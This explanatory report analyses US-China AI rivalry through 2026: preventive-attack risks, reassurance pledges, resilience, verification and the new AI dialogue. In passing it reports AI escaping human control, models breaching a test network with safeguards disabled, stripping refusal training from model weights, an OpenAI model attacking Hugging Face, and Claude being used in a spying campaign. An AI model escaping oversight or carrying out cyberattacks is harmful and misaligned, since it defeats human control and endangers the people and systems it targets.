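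The two statements may be compatible. A company can rely heavily on AI to build its models and still improve them no faster than before, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Alternatively, something may have changed between October and November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The October figures are more useful because they are specific.

Other laboratories report that AI does a rapidly growing share of the work. 虎嗅网 says that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%, and that OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much work the AI does. They don't show how much faster the research goes, since agents may spend time on tasks that no researcher would have bothered to do.

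To see why the difference is large, suppose AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.1 times |
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

If AI leads a quarter of the research, the speed-up should be modest, which fits DeepMind's report. But raising AI's share from 90% to 95% would double the speed, so research could speed up slightly for a long time and then suddenly. A rival that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might get very little warning. The calculation probably exaggerates the later speeds, since experiments take time and chips however quickly an AI can plan them.

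Outside measurements of progress do not suggest an explosion either. The trend in Epoch AI's index has been a straight line since September 2024. The Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that line, but one model is not enough to show that the trend has changed.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Even a rapid American advance would give China little reason to attack unless its leaders thought AGI would be decisive. CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy on AGI and concludes that Beijing's approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four.

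The most common view among specialists is that the Chinese government cares more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). AEI, an American think tank, cites Xi Jinping's call at a Politburo session for an "application-oriented approach". The Wire China calls the idea that both countries are racing to AGI powerful but misleading.

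Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, however, argues that the Chinese government treats AI adoption and AGI as mutually reinforcing, and that its August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy ties frontier models to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese support for robots and other AI with a physical body as a different path to AGI from the large models that American companies favour.

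If Hannas and colleagues are right, American analysts who look only for giant data centres might conclude that China isn't trying to build AGI. Chinese leaders who think AGI will come from robots in factories might also be less alarmed by an American lead in language models. The disagreement is partly about whose aims count as China's, since companies such as DeepSeek openly say AGI is their goal, regardless of the government's priorities.

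### What Beijing says about the danger

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

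The essay is evidence that some Chinese officials do not regard superintelligence as science fiction. Its implications for war are less clear. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow its own projects and to want a treaty. But it also has a reason, described by Hendrycks and colleagues, to sabotage an American project, because an AI that escaped American control would endanger China too.

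An essay in a party journal does not show that Chinese leaders are close to deciding to use force. A preventive attack would depend more on whether they believed that the United States would use superintelligence to dominate China and that little time remained to prevent it. In 2025, Triolo thought officials in Beijing knew of the American debate about decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. That may have changed since, but Chinese leaders would be unlikely to announce it.

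### What Washington says about winning

American officials are more open about wanting to win. President Trump's slogan is that whoever wins AI wins, and Rendall and colleagues note that he has also said the United States is "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". According to The Wire China, the administration still presents AI as a contest that only one country can win.

Some of this language comes from companies that benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology firms have used the race with China to argue for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation, though it accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat. A Chinese analyst cannot easily tell lobbying from policy, and might reasonably prepare for the worst.

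"Winning" may also mean selling more chips and models than China does, which would not be a reason for war. Neither government has publicly said it would use force to stop the other from building AGI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both have voiced concern about the risks of AI, and both have agreed to talk about them. A government that is still willing to talk probably does not think this is its last chance to attack.

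### What satellites can see

Each side can find the other's largest data centres fairly easily. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The images show buildings where villages used to be. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Intelligence agencies, with better satellites and other sources, can presumably learn more.

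The images cannot show what work is going on inside. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many kinds of user. An analyst could therefore estimate how powerful a data centre is without knowing whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which suggests that the country does not yet have a good one.

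Visibility also differs between the two countries. American companies announce many of their sites and sell their models worldwide, but keep their newest systems private. Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their models, which lets American experts study them closely. However, MiniMax had not released the weights of M4 when Artificial Analysis tested it.

### Whether an attack could stop the rival

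China would need to do enormous damage to cancel the American advantage in chips. Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, so an attack would have to remove 96% of Nvidia's output to bring it down to Huawei's level. The American industry is concentrated in a few companies, but each has data centres in many places. An attack on Colossus 2 would be a major act of war but would leave most American computing power intact.

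If the United States crippled one Chinese laboratory, another might take its place within months, and some of the researchers could change employers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China, and MiniMax's jump in December supports this view. However, China's developers all compete for a limited supply of chips, so an attack on chip factories would affect all of them at once.

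Washington can already limit that supply through export controls, which do much of what a preventive attack would aim to do, at far lower risk. The United States therefore has less reason to use force while it is ahead. But Beijing may see the same controls as an early stage of the domination it fears.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the only single target that would matter enough. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its factories are on the island. In 2025 it began making Nvidia's newest chips in Arizona, but at first it had to send them to Taiwan for the final stage of packaging. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off American companies' main supply of advanced AI chips without an attack on American territory.

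Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. American export controls could strengthen this motive. If the controls succeed in making Chinese developers less dependent on chips made in Taiwan, those developers would lose less if a blockade stopped the factories. The controls would not reduce the damage a war would do to the rest of China's economy.

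A blockade would slow the United States more than it would help China. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and would add another 100 next year, while Chinese companies have 10 and would add 4. If Taiwan's factories stopped, a year later American companies would still have 100 units and Chinese companies would have 14. Chinese companies would need over 20 more years to catch up at that rate. China would gain more if it could capture the factories and run them, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

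AI alone is a weak reason to attack Taiwan. It is more dangerous when added to the existing dispute, in which China claims the island and the United States might defend it. A government already close to war over Taiwan's status could decide to fight if it thought its rival was about to pull far ahead in AI.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks would carry less risk than missiles, and AI is making them easier. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A frontier laboratory would have people watching its network, so the test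 does not show that these models could break into that network.

The leading country also appears to have the advantage in cyber capabilities. In the summer of 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, then a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models with strong cyber skills. If this gap persists, the trailing country, which has more reason to sabotage its rival, will have weaker tools for doing so, and the leading country may be better at finding and repairing its own flaws.

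China could partly make up for this by using American models. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. China also has skilled human hackers, who may already have unused access to American networks. The tests don't measure such access, and neither government would reveal it.

### Data centres already hit in war

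Armed forces have struck data centres before. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia hit a government data centre there with a cruise missile, according to Microsoft. The attack did limited harm because Ukraine had begun copying its data to computers abroad.

American companies' data centres came under attack in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Amazon said that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused structural damage and disrupted power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

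These cases show that relatively cheap weapons can disable a large commercial data centre, and that a country at war is willing to attack one. They are not examples of preventive attacks on AI, because the Amazon sites provided general computing services and are not known to have been training frontier models, and the United States was already at war with Iran.

The debate often overlooks the large AI data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf, where an attacker could damage American computing power without striking the United States itself. China might consider such an attack less likely to cause a nuclear war than a missile aimed at Tennessee. But it would achieve less, since most American computing power is at home, and it would make an enemy of the host country.

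### Which conditions hold

The table compares the conditions for a preventive attack with the evidence as of early December 2026. China is the potential attacker unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | Yes | Seven to nine months in models, far more in chips |
| Its lead is growing | Probably | 12 to 18 points on one index, over only six weeks |
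| AI research is accelerating sharply | Not visibly | Steady trends, though one recent model beat them |
| Large projects are visible | In part | Satellites show the sites but not the models |
| An attack on data centres would end the lead | No | Many sites and a very large advantage in chips |
| An attack on Taiwan's chip supply would slow the leader | Yes | Most advanced AI chips come from there |
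| The cost of open attack is bearable | No | Both countries have nuclear weapons |
| China's leaders expect American domination through AI | Cannot be observed | Public statements concern adoption and loss of control |
| China has the access it needs for serious sabotage | Cannot be observed | Neither attackers nor victims would disclose it |
| Unreleased American models are much better | Cannot be observed | Companies decide what to reveal |
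| American leaders would attack to keep a lead | Cannot be observed | They have other ways to slow China for now |

An open attack on the American AI industry looks very unlikely under these conditions, because it would probably fail to close the gap and could start a nuclear war. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out. An attacker would need only access to a network and a belief that delaying American AI has some value, and outsiders cannot check whether it has either.

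Some of the conditions that discourage an attack are more durable than others. The two countries' nuclear arsenals and the number of data centres will probably still deter an open attack in a few years. No acceleration in AI progress is visible today, but that could change within months, and employees of a few American companies would be the first to know. If Chinese intelligence learned of it from them, China's belief about the size of the gap, which matters most, could change before the acceleration appeared on any public index.

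## Reassurance, resilience and agreement as alternatives

A government that fears an attack on its AI projects has options besides threatening to sabotage its rival's. It could convince the rival that it would not use better AI to destroy it, or make its own AI industry so hard to knock out that an attack would achieve little. The two governments could also agree on limits, if each could check that the other was keeping to them.

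### A promise not to destroy a rival

Patell and Guest call the first approach restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if its AI made that easy. It wouldn't have to slow its AI development or make sure China kept up.

Some Americans would object to offering an adversary any reassurance. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit too, since even a war it was likely to win would do it enormous harm. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

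The harder problem is making the promise believable, because of the commitment problem. One way is a costly signal, an action whose cost either reveals something about a government's intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. There are four kinds:

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Can it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
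| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets something back if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third country holds | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

The troops and the base are standard examples of how a country shows that it is willing to fight. The same methods fail to show restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units from a war, and dominating other countries would be worth 60 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to persuade China not to attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also gain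 the 60 later. China therefore can't conclude that a government is restrained from its willingness to accept such a loss.

### One pledge worked through

A pledge can work better if the government would lose something by breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, the American government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but China does not. The United States makes a pledge and would lose m by breaking it. China then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits while the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government that uses this advantage gets V_D − m, where V_D is the value of dominance, and China loses V_B. If the United States does not use the advantage, both sides get 0.

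If c stays at 20, V_D stays at 60 and V_B is 100, an aggressive government still gains 20 by breaking the pledge when m is 40. When m is 70, it would lose 10, so it keeps its word and China can safely wait. In general, the pledge holds only if m is at least as large as V_D.

Both kinds of government make the pledge, so China never learns which kind it faces. It doesn't need to know, because the penalty is large enough to restrain either kind.

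The weak point is that the penalty for breaking a promise might be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling the world as a tyrant has drawbacks compared with being richer and more inventive than everyone else, but they doubt it would be enough.

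### When power and leaders change

The gain from breaking the pledge could also grow after the government makes it. If advances in AI raised V_D from 60 to 300, a penalty of 70 would no longer be enough to deter a breach. The penalty itself could shrink in value, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

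Their "type shift" problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Voters may elect a different president, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and uses its advantage. China then loses 100p on average if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most 20%. In general, China waits only if p is at most c ÷ V_B.

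This condition assumes that any government that turns aggressive will use its advantage. But under the earlier condition, even an aggressive government keeps the pledge if the penalty m is at least V_D. A change of leader is therefore dangerous only if the penalty is too small to restrain the new leader, which is more likely after a large shift in power.

### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

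The calculation so far assumes China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but real Chinese leaders would have doubts. Suppose they see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States gets it if it is. The chance that the United States will be able to dominate China is then 30%. With the same costs as before, China would attack only if it thought an American government with this power was more than 67% likely to use it (20 ÷ 30), compared with 20% when China was certain of the advantage.

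Moderate reassurance might therefore be enough, even if complete reassurance is impossible. The promise may not have to last forever either, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up or gain some other advantage needs to trust it only until then.

However, these doubts may fade as AI improves. If China came to see a 90% chance that a decisive advantage was possible and a 90% chance that the United States would get it, the limit would fall to about 25%. A pledge that was convincing in 2026 could then fail even if American behaviour did not change.

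Even if China fully believed an American promise, it would still fear an AI that escaped American control, and the United States could still launch a limited attack on Chinese data centres to preserve a monopoly on AGI.

### Removing the option

A government could try to make domination impossible instead of just harmful to whoever attempts it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacked the most threatening abilities, such as designing weapons that nobody could defend against, or AI that refused to use them even when the government ordered it to.

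Nobody can do this reliably yet, since users still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI with no obviously dangerous abilities might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. If the designers chose the limits badly, that refusal would make the mistake very hard to correct.

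Weaker versions are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI should behave. Congress could demand a larger say in any decision to strike first, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which would exclude an attack that machines completed in an hour. Publishing new rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that the United States would soon have them.

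Patell and Guest also describe several mechanisms that they consider very unlikely today. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles the plan in *AI 2040* to put American data centres in Mongolia. In the worked example, the chips would have to be worth at least 60 to restrain an aggressive government. Such a government might also try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

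Another mechanism is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, but each side would have a reason to push for a definition of "attack" that it secretly knew how to fake. Simpler limits, such as a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory, would be harder to cheat.

Penalties could also be automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. The sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depends on other countries to carry it out. A false alarm could also trigger an automatic penalty, which would be disastrous if the penalty were the destruction of a country's data centres.

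### Making an attack pointless

The United States could also protect itself without persuading anyone of its good intentions. Under a strategy Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, it would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

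Resilience could make a preventive attack less attractive, as the earlier calculation shows. A government that saw a 30% chance of catastrophe from waiting and a 50% chance of removing the danger by attacking would accept up to an 18% risk of general war. If resilience cut the attack's chance of success to 10%, the government would accept only about a 4% risk.

Rideout's main advantage is that the United States could adopt it alone, without trusting or inspecting China. Countering a rival's weapons would also make the race less frightening, since a country that can still defend itself after coming second has less reason to attack or to cut corners on safety.

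But American resilience would reduce China's ability to attack without reducing its fear. That fear would probably fall most if China's own nuclear forces could survive whatever American AI produced. The United States cannot build that resilience for China, and many American officials would not want China to have it. A rival might also attack before hardening was finished, which is why supporters of MAIM oppose it.

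### Restraint and resilience together

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines the two approaches in a strategy that Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States shows restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
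- It keeps investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry, and society in general, much harder to disrupt.

The promise is the opposite of the threat in MAIM. Resilience is the most important element, and it extends well beyond data centres to infrastructure, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a growing number of separate threats, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centres would not stop these threats. In February 2026 he thought the first such incidents might come within months, and by July an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face.

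The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. Mazarr argues that in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, cause and effect are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Like Fearon, he expects many advances to take years to bring a practical advantage. If he is right, neither country will suddenly gain dominance over the other, so there will be no obvious last chance to attack.

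The steady progress of 2026 fits this picture, though automated research could still bring a sudden acceleration. Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold could change both governments' calculations. The trailing country would then have the strongest reason to break a promise not to attack, so peace would depend on resilience and the fear of retaliation.

The four elements could also work against one another. A country that invests heavily to avoid falling behind, and spies intensively on its rival, looks much like one that is racing and choosing targets. The promise would be harder to believe if Washington also followed CNAS's recommendation to rehearse how to stop a Chinese AGI project.

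### Why inspections threaten secrets

Promises would be easier to trust if each government could check what the other was doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have visible facilities and relatively few uses, but civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often work the same way. To rule out military use, an inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets.

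Suppose inspectors must see at least 60% of what happens in a data centre to catch cheating reliably, but the owner will show them no more than 40% because the rest would reveal how to copy its models or where its forces are weak. No inspection agreement is then possible, even if both governments want one. At a nuclear plant, inspectors might need to see only 30% and the owner might tolerate 50%, which leaves room for an agreement. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better inspection technology could help, either by letting inspectors learn more from what they see or by hiding the parts they don't need.

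Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, rather than limiting AI itself. The cartel could use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols, for example. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for approved systems and help with the cost of compliance, and companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

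The collection's editors say this replaces a technically intractable problem with a politically difficult one. It would help with drones and command systems, but less with a race to superintelligence, because a company could develop a superintelligence as a civilian product and the government could take it over later. A cheat could also leave the watermark off a military system, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked systems.

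### What governments can verify now

China could trust a guarantee about American AI only if it knew that the systems it can see are safe and that no dangerous ones are hidden. Patell and Guest describe the technology for checking a known system as being at a relatively early stage. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would have to confirm that a model had not changed since they tested it, ideally without learning how to build it.

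Special hardware might help by limiting what AI chips can do. One such system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, could take several years to develop, according to its designers. That may be too slow if AI research becomes mostly automated before the end of the decade.

Proving that no secret project exists is probably harder. Governments might have to track most of the computing power in each other's countries. If a country had three million H100 chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 30,000 could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. An agreement that limited only much larger training runs would be easier to check, but it would permit more dangerous models.

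Inspectors could probably confirm today that a large data centre had been switched off, but not that a working one was training only harmless models. In a trust dilemma, even imperfect checks could help if they gave each side enough confidence in the other.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments began talking about AI again before they had solved any of these problems. President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced it, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it informally.

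Both governments also said they wanted a relationship of "strategic stability". In American arms control, the term usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. But in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two official accounts and found that the governments meant different things by it.

Accounts of the first round of talks also conflicted. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* carried a Reuters report that Bessent would lead a dialogue in mid-September, but it also said a White House official had denied that any such meeting was planned. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That day Xi met Trump in Washington and called for safeguards on AI, while Trump resisted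 curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The clearest written agreement came at the end of that visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. They establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The "next exchange" is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese text, which implies that both governments counted the earlier talks as the first. The American text uses "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The quoted passages do not limit AI development or provide for inspections.

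Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account doesn't say whether the exchange due in November took place.

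Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the American side made this claim, and Xinhua's account does not mention an agreement of this kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work.

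### Which proposals these steps resemble

| Step | Evidence for it | Closest proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' texts | Diplomacy as part of restraint | A penalty for breaking promises |
| Incident channel | Both governments' texts | Resilient Equilibrium | A way to prove what caused an incident |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of what Xi said | None in particular | A definition |
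| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's spoken statement | Rules for military AI, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest | A written text and a way to check |

The dialogue is closest to what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice and so prove little. They still see some value in it, because regular meetings can show whether a government's aims are changing, which helps with the type shift problem, and give officials somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) point to a less idealistic benefit, the insight Washington gains into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Seeking that insight fits the second element of Mazarr's strategy, but it could make Chinese officials more guarded.

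The incident channel could do more to prevent a war by mistake. Suppose an AI attacks a Chinese data centre and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. A denial would not change that estimate, since a guilty government would deny it too. But if an innocent government could produce convincing records 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake them only 10% of the time, such records would lower the estimate to about 11%. The channel would therefore be much more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand on what evidence to share. Supporters of MAIM could also welcome it, because they want rivals to explain what would provoke sabotage.

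Keeping humans in military decisions would reduce the danger of a "flash war" between automated weapons, but it would not stop a deliberate preventive attack, which a human leader would order anyway. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not.

Competition continued alongside the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Tighter restrictions do not help persuade Beijing that the United States would use a larger lead with restraint.

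Mazarr's proposal centres on a promise that neither country will attack the other's AI projects. Neither the September passages nor Xinhua's November account includes this promise. The two governments could make it without solving most inspection problems, because a missile strike on a data centre would be obvious. Covert sabotage would be much harder to prove, and it is also the attack either government is most likely to attempt.
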